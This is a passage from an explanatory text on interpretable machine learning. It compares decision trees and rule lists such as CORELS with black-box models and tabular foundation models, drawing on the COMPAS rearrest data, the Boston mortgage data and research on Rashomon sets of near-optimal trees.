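| Car ratings | 0.932 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Credit | 0.645 | 0.657 | 0.716 | 0.071 |
| Forest cover | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Gestures | 0.448 | 0.596 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

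The average gap is 0.069, but it varies a lot between datasets. A bank might accept a 0.015 loss in accuracy for a model it can read, but the tree for the gesture data is so much worse that it would be hard to justify. Those data consist of 32 numerical measurements, and a tree's steps are likely to be a handicap on data of that sort. In the car data, every feature is a category, and the single tree beats the forest.

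The table marks the trees as "fully interpretable", but some of them may be enormous. Elhadri and colleagues tuned the maximum depth over 5, 10, 15 and 20, and they don't report which values were selected. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, while one of depth 20 can have more than a million. The forest cover dataset has 581,012 records, enough to fill a very deep tree, so the tree that scored 0.844 could easily have thousands of leaves. A tree small enough to follow by hand would probably score lower, which would make the loss in score from using a readable tree on that dataset more than 0.098.

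The paper gives the same label to its own model, a neural network with short rules describing its internal features. The model scores 0.878 on forest cover, better than the tree, but its predictions there combine an average of 115 active features. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that many active features limit interpretability. The label seems to reflect the kind of model more than whether a person could work through it.

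### The newest black boxes

Tabular foundation models have overtaken boosted trees as the most accurate models on standard tests of tabular data. These are neural networks trained in advance on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new dataset, such a model takes the training cases as input and predicts the rest without building a separate model.

The main benchmark for comparing them is TabArena, which has 51 datasets. It ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A model wins against another on a dataset if its error is lower, and a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91% of the time. TabArena sets the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000.

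Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports an Elo rating of 1,866 for the company's main model, against 1,404 for LightGBM and 1,352 for XGBoost, two boosted-tree programs that were each tuned and had their best versions combined. By the Elo formula, TabPFN-3.5 should beat LightGBM on about 93% of datasets. These are the developer's own results, but *TabAbax* (2026), which presents a rival model, gives the boosted trees almost the same ratings (1,410 and 1,359) and ranks them 25th and 36th out of 99 methods in its October 2026 standings.

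Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a model could win nearly every dataset by a hair. Other measures suggest that the margins are real but moderate:

- Prior Labs also reports "improvability", which is how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset is than that of the model in question. The average is 17% for XGBoost and 7% for TabPFN-3.5. For classification with two outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If XGBoost had an AUC of 0.900 on some dataset, an error 17% lower would mean an AUC of 0.917.
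- *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) finds an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.010 to 0.047.
- In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beats the boosting program CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets about which borrowers default.

The lead is smaller on messier data. BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets, includes tests where a model must predict outcomes for a later period or for a new group, such as a hospital it has no records from. According to the ratings in *TabAbax*, Google's foundation model TabFM should beat LightGBM on 89% of datasets in TabArena but only 67% in BeyondArena. Prior Labs says that tuned conventional neural networks still do best on BeyondArena's grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets.

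Rankings like these can also hide cases where an older method is good enough. Tschalzev and colleagues show that a model that finished sixth on every dataset could still rank first on Elo if its rivals were less consistent. When they added models to TabArena roughly in order of release, they found that on nine of the 51 datasets no newer model improved on the older baselines, which included forests, some boosted trees and a linear model.

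None of the 27 models in the benchmark is a single tree. Its reference point is a forest, so it measures how much the newest models improve on ensembles but not the gap between an ensemble and a readable tree. Adding XNNTAB's average gap of 0.069 to the 0.026 gap between XGBoost and TabPFN would be wrong, because the two figures come from different datasets and may use different measures. Still, a tree that falls well short of XGBoost probably falls further short of the best model available now.

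### Searching for the best small tree

Some of a tree's losses come from the way the algorithm builds it. The five-leaf Titanic tree starts with sex, like almost any greedy tree for these data. But a tree with four leaves can make exactly the same predictions:

- Was the person in third class?
  - Yes: predict death (706 people, 528 died)
  - No: was the person female?
    - Yes: predict survival (274 people, 254 survived)
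    - No: was the person a child?
      - Yes: predict survival (16 people, all survived)
      - No: predict death (1,205 people, 942 died)

A greedy learner wouldn't find this tree, because splitting on third class first lowers the impurity only to 0.433, a much smaller drop than splitting on sex gives. Once it has split on sex, it has to split on third class twice, once among the women and once among the boys. With only four leaves allowed, it uses the fourth to separate boys from men, which corrects no mistakes by itself. The greedy four-leaf tree therefore makes 477 mistakes and the best one makes 461, a difference of 0.7 percentage points in accuracy.

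Optimal tree algorithms look for the best tree of this kind directly. One of the best known is GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees). Like pruning, it minimises the error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, but it considers all possible trees instead of only the pruned versions of one greedy tree. With a penalty of 10 mistakes per leaf, the four-leaf tree above totals 461 + 40 = 501. The greedy tree totals 507 with three leaves and 511 with five.

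Most datasets allow far too many possible trees to check one by one, so the algorithm has to rule out large numbers of them without building them. Once it has found a tree with a total of 501, it can discard any tree that puts all the adults in one leaf, because that leaf alone would make 654 mistakes, one for each adult who survived. It can also discard every tree with five or more leaves, because no tree makes fewer than 461 mistakes on this table and five leaves would bring the total to at least 511. When no remaining tree could beat 501, the algorithm has proved that its tree is the best.

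This takes time. GOSDT also works on yes-or-no features, so an analyst first has to turn a number such as age into a set of yes-or-no questions. A newer algorithm, SPLIT, is faster because it searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best tree.

On real datasets, the main gain from optimal search seems to be smaller trees. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, GOSDT's trees were much smaller than the greedy ones and took roughly 100 times as long to train. Accuracy was about equal, with the greedy trees slightly ahead. An optimal search can still trail slightly because the greedy trees could be larger, and the best tree for the training data isn't always the best for new cases. The study doesn't compare trees of equal size, so it probably understates how much optimal search helps someone who can only use a small tree.

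In *Transparent AI by Design* (2025), Demirović, who works on optimal tree algorithms, describes a project to predict whether a mutation in a human protein is likely to cause cancer. The researchers had tried greedy trees, found them unsatisfactory and settled on a complex boosted ensemble. Demirović then searched exhaustively for small trees, using the same data and the same training-test split. He found one with only three questions and an F1 score of about 93%, roughly equal to the ensemble's.

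In that project, the greedy algorithm caused the loss of accuracy that had seemed to come from using a readable model. Demirović picked the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Demirović also concedes that a much larger greedy tree can sometimes be more accurate than a small optimal one.

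## Predicting rearrest in Florida with a few rules

The best-known example of a small model performing as well as a black box comes from the American courts. A list of three rules predicts rearrest about as accurately as a commercial risk score that uses more than a hundred facts about each defendant.

### COMPAS and the Broward County records

The score, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), belongs to the company Equivant, formerly Northpointe. Courts use it in decisions about bail and parole. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, its main version has 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. A score of 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning, and Equivant keeps the formula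 secret.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of the COMPAS scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* summarises its main finding. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it wrongly rated white defendants as low risk almost twice as often as black defendants.

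ProPublica also released its data, which let other researchers compare COMPAS with simpler models. Much of their work uses a file that records whether each of 7,214 people faced a new criminal charge within two years of the assessment.

### Lay people, and a model with two facts

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicts better than ordinary people. They hired 400 workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave each worker short descriptions of 50 defendants. The descriptions covered 1,000 people from the Broward data, so 20 workers judged each defendant. Each description gave seven facts, including age, sex and criminal history, but not race. After each prediction, the worker learned whether it was right.

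The workers were right 62.1% of the time on average. Pooling the 20 predictions for each defendant raised their accuracy to 67%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Dressel and Farid also trained logistic regressions. One that used all seven facts was 66.6% accurate, and one that used only age and the number of previous convictions was almost exactly as accurate as COMPAS.

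In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, criminal justice researchers Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues pointed out that COMPAS did beat the individual workers by a statistically significant margin, and that only the pooled judgment of 20 people matched it. Unlike judges, the workers also read only facts that predict reoffending, without the irrelevant detail in a real case, and got feedback after every answer.

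Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result: people were 64% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate. But people did worse than the algorithms on three other datasets. One of these recorded whether the Broward defendants were rearrested for violent crime, and only 11% were. On that dataset, COMPAS was 89% accurate, while people were 83% accurate with feedback and 60% without it.

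These replies weaken the claim that courts could replace COMPAS with untrained people, but they hardly affect the case for the two-fact model, which needs no human judgment. Holsinger and colleagues' complaint about the selected facts even suggests that a short checklist contains much of the useful information.

Lin and colleagues give one reason to doubt that two facts are enough. A model that predicts no violent rearrests is also 89% accurate, so models can have similar accuracy despite real differences. They therefore also measured how well each method ranked people by risk, using two datasets from other states with ten more facts about each person, on topics such as work and drug use. The extra facts hardly changed the accuracy of their logistic regression but improved its rankings. In a state where 9% of people returned to prison, the half that the regression ranked as riskiest included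 80% of those who returned, compared with 58% for the half that human participants ranked as riskiest.

### A short list with a proof

A logistic regression with two features is easy to write down, but most people would need a calculator to use it. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) developed CORELS, an algorithm that learns a simpler kind of model called a rule list. A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a case decides the prediction.

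A rule list is a one-sided decision tree in which one answer to each question leads straight to a prediction and the other leads to the next question. The best four-leaf tree for the Titanic has this shape. A rule can also combine two conditions, such as being young and being male, which an ordinary tree would test in separate splits.

Like GOSDT, CORELS minimises the error rate plus a penalty for size. For the Broward data the penalty was 0.005 per rule, so an extra rule had to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people. There were about 122 possible conditions, and about 25 billion ways to pick and order five of them. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list of up to five rules would take about nine hours, and every list of up to ten, 21 million years.

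CORELS avoids most of this work in three ways:

- Like GOSDT, it rules out many candidates at once, by discarding every list whose first few rules already make too many mistakes.
- Two lists that start with the same rules in a different order cover the same people with those rules. The algorithm keeps only the more accurate order.
- As with the Titanic crewmen, some mistakes are unavoidable because people with identical records had different outcomes. The algorithm counts these mistakes in advance, which lets it reject bad lists sooner.

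The last method matters most for the Broward data. With it, the search found the best list in about a second and proved it was the best in about a minute. Without it, the search was still far from finished after two hours. The proof applies only to the training data, the available conditions and the chosen penalty.

The list that Angelino and colleagues print is:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest.
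2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

The researchers tested the method on the 6,907 people with complete records, using ten-fold cross-validation. The ten lists that CORELS learned were nearly identical to the printed one, with slightly different age bands. Their average accuracy on the held-back people was 66.5%, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when a medium or high score counts as a prediction of rearrest. Random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines (another kind of black box) did not differ significantly in accuracy from the rule lists.

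The comparison put the black boxes at some disadvantage. Angelino and colleagues ran them with default settings and gave them yes-or-no features such as age bands, so a forest couldn't use a defendant's exact age. A carefully tuned forest with the full data might do a little better. But Dressel and Farid's regressions scored about the same as the lists, so no model is likely to get much more accuracy from these facts.

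When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use only age and prior offences, it found the same list in all ten rounds. The list predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to COMPAS's. The list is unusually stable for a learned model, partly because the penalty was high. When Angelino and colleagues lowered it, the lists varied more.

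### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, uses this result to argue that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can read from the start. If a readable model is as accurate as a black box, the black box has costs and no compensating benefit. She describes several of these costs:

- Clerks make mistakes when they enter data. If they get 1% of answers wrong, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of at least one error, and a defendant who can't check the calculation may never find out. A form with three answers has a 3% chance.
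- Judges have to combine a score with what they know about the case. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Anyone can tell from the CORELS list that it ignores the charge too.
- The company that sells a secret model profits from it but doesn't serve the extra prison time if the score is wrong.

She also argues that readable models can be more accurate, because analysts who understand a model can find faults in their data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, changing the algorithm altered performance by at most 1%, while reading the models and then correcting the data improved it much more.

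Rudin suggests that governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes uses whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. It seems easier to enforce, because a ban applies only after someone finds an equally accurate readable model, and the seller has little reason to look for one.

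The Broward data set is too small to rule out a difference of one percentage point in accuracy between two models. If the models disagree about 30% of the 6,907 people, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so a test could easily miss a true gap of one point. COMPAS has assessed more than a million people, so a gap that size could mean 10,000 more wrong predictions. Someone who cares only about accuracy could therefore still prefer a black box, but they would need better evidence than anyone has for COMPAS.

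A different objection, from Holsinger and colleagues, is that prediction is only one purpose of risk assessment. Probation officers also want to know about problems they can help with, such as drug use or unemployment, which a rule list about age, sex and prior offences doesn't cover. But their need for this information is a reason to collect it, and doesn't require a secret formula for combining it.

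### Why an accurate simple model might exist

CORELS shows that a simple model exists for one dataset. Rudin's more general argument uses the Rashomon set, the set of all models of a given kind that perform within a small stated margin of the best. The name comes from an Akira Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) score decision trees with the same penalised score as GOSDT. The set contains every tree whose score is within some percentage of the lowest. On the Titanic data, with a penalty of 10 mistakes per leaf, the best tree scored 501. A 1% margin allows scores up to 506 and excludes the greedy trees, which scored 507 and 511, while a 2% margin allows scores up to 511.02 and includes both.

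Semenova, Rudin and Parr developed the argument formally in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). In outline, it goes like this:

1. A limited amount of data often can't separate the best model from many others that do almost as well, so the Rashomon set is large.
2. Suppose that every complex model has a simple model near it, meaning one whose predictions are nearly the same.
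3. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain some complex model and everything near it, then it must also contain a simple model.
4. That simple model is almost as accurate as the best one on the training data. Because there are far fewer simple models than complex ones, it is also less likely to have done well by luck, so it should hold up on new cases.

The argument depends heavily on the second step. A Rashomon set could contain billions of deep trees that differ only in unimportant branches, with no small tree among them. So having many models in the set doesn't guarantee a simple one; the set also has to extend to the part of the model space where simple models are. Rudin presents the argument as a reason to expect simple models in many fields, but she only suspects that large Rashomon sets are common.

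Her evidence is that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. In the Broward study, for example, Dartmouth reports that COMPAS and the pooled workers agreed on only 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants, so they disagreed on 308. Since the workers were right on 670 defendants and COMPAS on 652, the workers must have been right in 163 of the disagreements and COMPAS in 145. Two predictors can thus be about equally accurate while treating nearly a third of people differently, which is a problem for anyone the chosen predictor treats worse, as the Boston mortgage data will show.

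Noise in the outcomes makes such ties more likely. Suppose that 100 defendants have the same recorded facts and 90 of them are later rearrested. A model that predicts rearrest for the group makes 10 mistakes, and a model that predicts the opposite makes 90, so only one of these predictions is any good. If 55 are rearrested, the two predictions make 45 and 55 mistakes. In general, for a group of *n* people with a rearrest rate of *p*:

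Extra mistakes from the worse prediction = *n* × |2*p* − 1|

The closer *p* is to one half, the less the model's prediction affects the number of mistakes. With a margin of 35 mistakes, a model could make the worse prediction for three groups like the second one and remain in the Rashomon set. A simple model can do without rules for such groups.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen, Parr and Rudin describe another effect of noise. Noisy outcomes make complex models more likely to fit accidents in the training data and then fail on held-back cases. Analysts who use cross-validation therefore move to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models tend to be nearly optimal.

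The same reasoning makes the result less impressive. If chance or unrecorded facts largely determine who gets rearrested, no model will predict rearrest well, and a short list of rules can easily match the best one. A list that is right 66% of the time may be as accurate as COMPAS and still not be accurate enough to justify keeping someone in jail.

Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can be hard. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible trees of depth 4. Heile and colleagues cite work by Semenova and others in which even large Rashomon sets, allowing an extra error of five percentage points, contained only about 10<sup>−37</sup> percent of all possible models. An analyst picking trees at random would almost certainly not find one. PRAXIS, the algorithm Heile and colleagues developed, recovers nearly the whole set of good small trees far faster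 than earlier methods. An analyst can then search the set for a tree that uses particular features or treats groups more equally.

### Beyond tables with meaningful columns

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to structured data with meaningful features. In Broward County, each person's record already contained age and prior offences, which both summarise a lot. Angelino and colleagues also replaced ProPublica's single age band for everyone under 25 with narrower ones, which made the rule about 18-to-20-year-olds possible. If the input had been the raw text of police reports, someone would have had to extract facts like these before any list of three rules could work.

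Other tables meet the condition. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and her team won a prize with one. But tables don't always have a good readable model. In the comparison of trees with XGBoost, the single tree did far worse than XGBoost on the gesture measurements.

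Images are harder, because a rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a reader. Rudin proposes building a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. To identify a bird, for example, the network compares the bird's head and throat with those of known species and adds up the similarities. She says these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on.

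This kind of readability is much weaker than the CORELS list's. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched one head with another, but not why it scored them as similar, because a neural network still computes the score. For open-ended text, nobody has a readable model that performs nearly as well as a large language model. The Rashomon argument doesn't rule one out, but there is little reason here to believe its second step, that a simple model lies near every complex one.

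### Errors in the file, and arrests that aren't crimes

ProPublica's file also has a known error. It takes two years of records to show that someone was not rearrested within two years, so ProPublica dropped people with shorter records, but only if they had not been rearrested. The economist Matias Barenstein showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that this raised the rearrest rate in the file from about 36% to 45%.

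The mistake has little effect on the measured accuracy of COMPAS, but it exaggerates how much better COMPAS is than simply predicting that nobody will be rearrested. That prediction is correct for 55% of people in the original file and 64% in the corrected one. A score that is 66% accurate beats it by about 11 percentage points in the original file and 2 in the corrected one.

The correction could also change the rules, because it removes about 31% of the people with a rearrest. If it removed them evenly from every group, a group with a rearrest rate of 55% in the original file would have a true rate of about 46%, and the best prediction would switch to no rearrest. The same would happen to any group with an original rate between 50% and 59%. The CORELS list is provably optimal for its training data, but the proof doesn't establish that those data are correct.

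A correct file would still record charges instead of crimes. Some people commit crimes and never get caught, and others face charges for things they didn't do. Dressel and Farid note that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. If police search some neighbourhoods more heavily, people who live there will have more prior offences on record and more rearrests. A model will then learn to predict rearrest from prior offences, even if people elsewhere break the law just as often.

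Some researchers use convictions instead. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, from 2025, predicts reconviction within three years to avoid some of the bias in arrest data. Convictions exclude charges that fail in court, but they still miss crimes that the police never discovered.

### What the rules make visible

The CORELS list is simulatable, so a reader can look for odd results by trying it on imaginary defendants. The table compares it with the list that uses only age and prior offences:

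| Defendant | List with age, sex and priors | List with age and priors |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 20, no prior offences | Rearrest | No rearrest |
| Man of 21, no prior offences | No rearrest | No rearrest |
| Woman of 20, three prior offences | No rearrest | Rearrest |
| Woman of 22, three prior offences | Rearrest | Rearrest |
| Man of 40, three prior offences | No rearrest | No rearrest |
| Man of 40, four prior offences | Rearrest | Rearrest |

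Age strongly influences the predictions. In the first list, a 20-year-old man with a clean record gets the same prediction as a 40-year-old with four prior offences, and the younger man's prediction changes when he turns 21. A court might reasonably refuse to hold someone based on age and sex alone. A defence lawyer would struggle to find out whether COMPAS does anything similar.

The list predicts rearrest for the 22-year-old woman but not for the 20-year-old woman with the same record. It seems unlikely that risk rises with age in this way. More probably, the data included too few women under 21 with two or three prior offences to justify another rule. The list that uses only two facts doesn't have this problem, and its accuracy is also comparable to that of COMPAS, so a court could choose it instead.

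Both lists give only a yes or a no, so they can't distinguish a defendant just over the threshold from one with 20 prior offences. Rudin describes a readable alternative, a scoring system that adds or subtracts a point for each of five facts about age and past arrests. A judge can add up the score by hand, and the possible totals correspond to risks ranging from 12% to 95%.

The rules also help explain the racial gap that ProPublica found. CORELS never used race, even when Angelino and colleagues made it available, yet its lists had much the same pattern of errors as COMPAS. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more recorded offences, 4.4 compared with 2.6 for white defendants, so a rule about prior offences will flag more of them, including more who are not rearrested. A gap like the one in COMPAS can therefore arise without race as an input, although this doesn't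 prove that COMPAS works this way.

The list doesn't show whether the longer records reflect more crime, more policing or both. It also doesn't show why young men are rearrested so often. They may take more risks, spend more time in public places or attract more attention from the police, and the first rule would be the same in each case. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are not causal and that governments can't use them to make policy.

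## The Boston mortgage tree and the many trees that fit equally well

In a 1996 paper, Munnell and colleagues examined whether race affected who got a mortgage in Boston. They fitted a logistic regression to loan applications, with race as one of the features. The coefficient on race was statistically significant, with black applicants less likely to get a mortgage than non-black applicants whose other recorded features were the same. The finding started a long debate.

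Varian returned to the data in the 2014 paper that contains his Titanic trees. He applied the algorithm that chooses splits by significance tests to 2,380 applications with 12 features, and got a tree with 11 leaves. The first split is on whether an insurer had refused to insure the mortgage, and the next ones are on credit history and debt. Race appears only once, as the sixth split on the longest path. Only 317 applicants reach it, 71 of them black. These 317 have poor consumer credit scores but no public record of bad credit, and their debts and loans are not especially large.

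The tree misclassifies 228 applications (9.6%), and a simple logistic regression misclassifies 225 (9.5%). When Varian removed race from the data and grew the tree again, the new tree misclassified exactly the same applications as the first.

### How race can matter without changing a prediction

Varian only called it noteworthy that a tree without race fits the data just as well. He wrote that lenders or others might have discriminated elsewhere in the mortgage process, or that some of the other features might be highly correlated with race. The economist Arnold Kling went further in his blog post *Hal Varian on Big Data*, writing that the result "implies that race was not an important factor".

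That doesn't follow, partly because a count of mistakes doesn't reflect most changes in probability. A classification tree predicts refusal only in leaves where lenders refused more than half of the applicants. If they refused 10% of one group and 45% of another, the tree predicts approval for both, so separating the groups corrects no mistakes.

The Boston tree seems to contain a split of this kind. Since removing race left the tree's mistakes unchanged, the tree almost certainly made the same prediction in both leaves below the race split. But the algorithm split on race because refusal rates in the two leaves differed significantly (p = 0.021). So Varian's own tree is evidence of a racial difference in refusal rates among 317 fairly similar applicants.

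The regression also uses all 2,380 applications to estimate one coefficient for race, while the tree tests race separately within each group it has already formed. Suppose the applications fell into ten equal groups, each with 34 black applicants and 204 others, and lenders refused 20% of the black applicants and 12% of the others in every group. Within one group, the gap of 8 percentage points is about 1.1 standard errors, so the algorithm would rarely split on race there. Across all ten groups, it is about 3.5 standard errors, which a regression would easily detect.

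Part of the effect of race may also come through other features. If insurers treated black applicants worse and lenders followed the insurers' decisions, both the tree and the regression would attribute the resulting refusals to insurance.

None of this proves that Boston's lenders discriminated. The coefficient on race could reflect something that lenders knew about applicants and the researchers didn't record. But Varian's test can't rule out discrimination.

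### Two features that overlap

An invented example shows how one correlated feature can hide another. A lender decides on 200 applications:

| Applicants | Number | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, weak credit | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Black, good credit | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| White, weak credit | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| White, good credit | 80 | 8 | 10% |

Race and credit overlap heavily, but the lender refuses black applicants more often at both levels of credit.

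Splitting on credit gives refusal rates of 67% and 17%, while splitting on race gives 65% and 19%. Both splits divide the applicants into two groups of 100, so a greedy learner chooses credit because it has the larger gap between refusal rates. The tree then predicts refusal for everyone with weak credit and approval for everyone with good credit, which makes 33 + 17 = 50 mistakes.

Adding race below either branch changes no predictions, because the refusal rates for both races are above 50% on one branch (70% and 55%) and below 50% on the other (45% and 10%). The tree is wrong about the same 50 people with or without race. Yet the lender refuses black applicants with good credit four and a half times as often as white applicants with good credit.

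If the analyst removes credit instead and keeps race, the tree makes 54 mistakes. With neither feature, it makes 84. Adding race therefore corrects 30 mistakes when it is the only feature and none when credit is already in the tree. Removing a feature measures only what it adds to the other features.

A few decisions can also determine which feature hides the other. Suppose the lender had approved two more white applicants with weak credit and refused two more black applicants with good credit. The refusal rates would be 67% for black applicants and 17% for white applicants, and 65% for weak credit and 19% for good credit. The learner would split on race first, and the analyst could remove credit without changing any of the tree's mistakes. By Kling's reasoning, credit would not have been an important factor.

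### Small changes in the data, different trees

That reversal took four decisions out of 200. Near-ties like this one, or the one between age and class among the men and boys on the Titanic, make learned trees unstable. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) gives an example in which a small change swaps the top two features and can change everything below them.

According to *Boosted decision trees* (2022), an introduction for physicists, the different trees predict about equally well with enough data. That helps someone who only wants predictions, but a physicist who wants to interpret the splits still has to decide which tree to believe.

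*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) measures how often trees agree on the first split in several medical problems. For each problem, the researchers trained a large collection of trees and counted the features at the top:

- For patients treated with REBOA, a balloon that stops severe bleeding, 81% of the trees started with the pulse rate.
- For thrombosis, 60% started with the hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells.
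- For a type of tumour, 47% started with the sarcoma grade, which describes how abnormal the cancer cells look. More than half of the trees started with something else.

Agreement between trees also varied by position in the tree. 90% of the REBOA trees used a coma score on one side of the second level. On the other side, the second most common choice, respiratory rate, appeared in only 19%.

Some of this variation comes from chance differences between samples. In *Approximation Trees* (2018), researchers trained trees 100 times to imitate the same random forest. With a baseline method, almost every six-level tree had a unique structure. Their method, which generates more artificial cases until there is strong evidence for which split is best, produced a few dominant trees. Researchers can't add cases to the Boston data in this way, because the number of past applications is fixed.

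Searching for the best tree instead of growing one greedily seems to make the result only slightly more stable. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) tests trees that predict the time until an event such as death. When the researchers added noise to the training data, the optimised trees were generally slightly more stable than the greedy ones. A full search can choose a split that isn't the best locally but holds up better across samples. But it also considers many more trees, which gives it more opportunities to fit chance patterns in the data.

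Removing cases from the data can change which tree is best, but only within a limit. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses the same penalised score as GOSDT. Removing *K* cases can shift any tree's score by at most *K* mistakes, so a tree that was more than 2*K* behind can't become the best. On the Titanic table, the best tree scored 501 with a penalty of 10 mistakes per leaf. If an analyst removed 22 of the 2,201 people (1%), the new best tree would have scored at most 545 on the full table, or 8.8% above the original best.

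Small changes in the data therefore change which tree in the Rashomon set, the set of near-optimal trees, is best. When Xin and colleagues removed 1% of the cases from a survey about restaurant coupons, most of the trees that had scored well still did, but the best tree could change. An unstable learner picks a different tree from the set each time the data change, so it makes sense to look at the whole set.

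### Listing every good tree

In a passage quoted by the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, Varian called it strange to focus on sampling error in large datasets while ignoring uncertainty about the model. A commenter on Arnold Kling's blog recalled the economist Ed Leamer's old proposal to compute every regression that plausible theory allows and see whether a finding holds across them. Algorithms can now do something close to this for small decision trees.

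The invented lender's data are simple enough that we can find the Rashomon set by hand. With a penalty of 5 mistakes per leaf, the tree that splits only on credit has a score of 50 + 10 = 60, and the tree that splits only on race has a score of 54 + 10 = 64. Two more trees split on credit and then split one branch on race, and both have a score of 65. Every other tree has a score of at least 67. A margin of 10% above the lowest score allows scores up to 66, so the Rashomon set has four members.

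TreeFARMS, the algorithm that Xin and colleagues developed, was the first to list the complete set for sparse trees on real datasets. It works in three stages:

1. It uses GOSDT to find the best tree, whose score and the chosen margin set the limit.
2. It builds trees piece by piece. Like GOSDT and CORELS, it discards an unfinished tree, with everything that could grow from it, once the leaf penalties and unavoidable mistakes take it over the limit.
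3. For each remaining split, it lists the good subtrees on both sides and keeps every pair whose combined score is within the limit.

The sets get so large because of the last stage. If a split has 1,000 good subtrees on each side, pairing them can produce up to a million trees, but the algorithm only has to store the 2,000 subtrees and a record of which scores can be combined.

On Monk2, a test dataset with 169 cases, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds, using a 10% margin. A program that samples trees at random according to their probability found 488 distinct ones, and retraining ordinary tree learners on different subsets of the data gave about 20,000. Most of the trees from these two methods weren't good enough to be in the set TreeFARMS found. An analyst who retrains a tree a few hundred times therefore sees very little of that set.

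For the Broward County rearrest data, with 12 yes-or-no features, the set contained about 10<sup>12</sup> trees. The margin was a generous 15%, so these trees are not all equally good. If the best tree misclassifies a third of the defendants, a 15% margin lets in trees that misclassify five more in every hundred. With 6,907 people, a test could easily distinguish many of those trees from the best one.

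*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm, SORTeD, that produces the trees in order, starting with the best, so the user doesn't have to choose a margin in advance. Suppose the two best subtrees on the left of a split score 10 and 40, and the two best on the right score 10 and 32. The best combination scores 20, the next 42 and the one after that 50. The algorithm works out each combination only when needed, so the user can stop after 100 trees and know that they are the best 100. In tests on 30 datasets, with sets of up to a million trees, SORTeD was up to about 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

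PRAXIS, from Heile and colleagues, is faster but doesn't guarantee finding every tree. Before exploring a split, it quickly fills in the rest of the tree with an approximate method, and it drops the split if the result is over the limit. Where the exact set was available for comparison, PRAXIS found at least 98% of it on average. On a dataset about customers leaving a company, with 472 yes-or-no features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, while SORTeD took 34 hours.

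Like GOSDT, all three algorithms work only on yes-or-no features. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its algorithm can skip most of the possible dividing points, because moving one past *k* applicants changes the best achievable score by at most *k*. If a split at a debt-to-income ratio of 0.431 exceeds the limit by 20 mistakes, the algorithm can rule out every dividing point fewer than 20 applicants away. The researchers found that dividing numbers into coarse bands first can miss many good trees, important features, and people about whom the trees disagree.

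### How much the good trees disagree

Many of the millions of trees differ only in a minor branch or in the order of their questions, so they don't necessarily give different explanations. The best four-leaf tree for the Titanic data and the greedy five-leaf tree make identical predictions, but one splits first on third class and the other on sex. A reader who assumed that the first question was the most important would draw a different conclusion from each tree.

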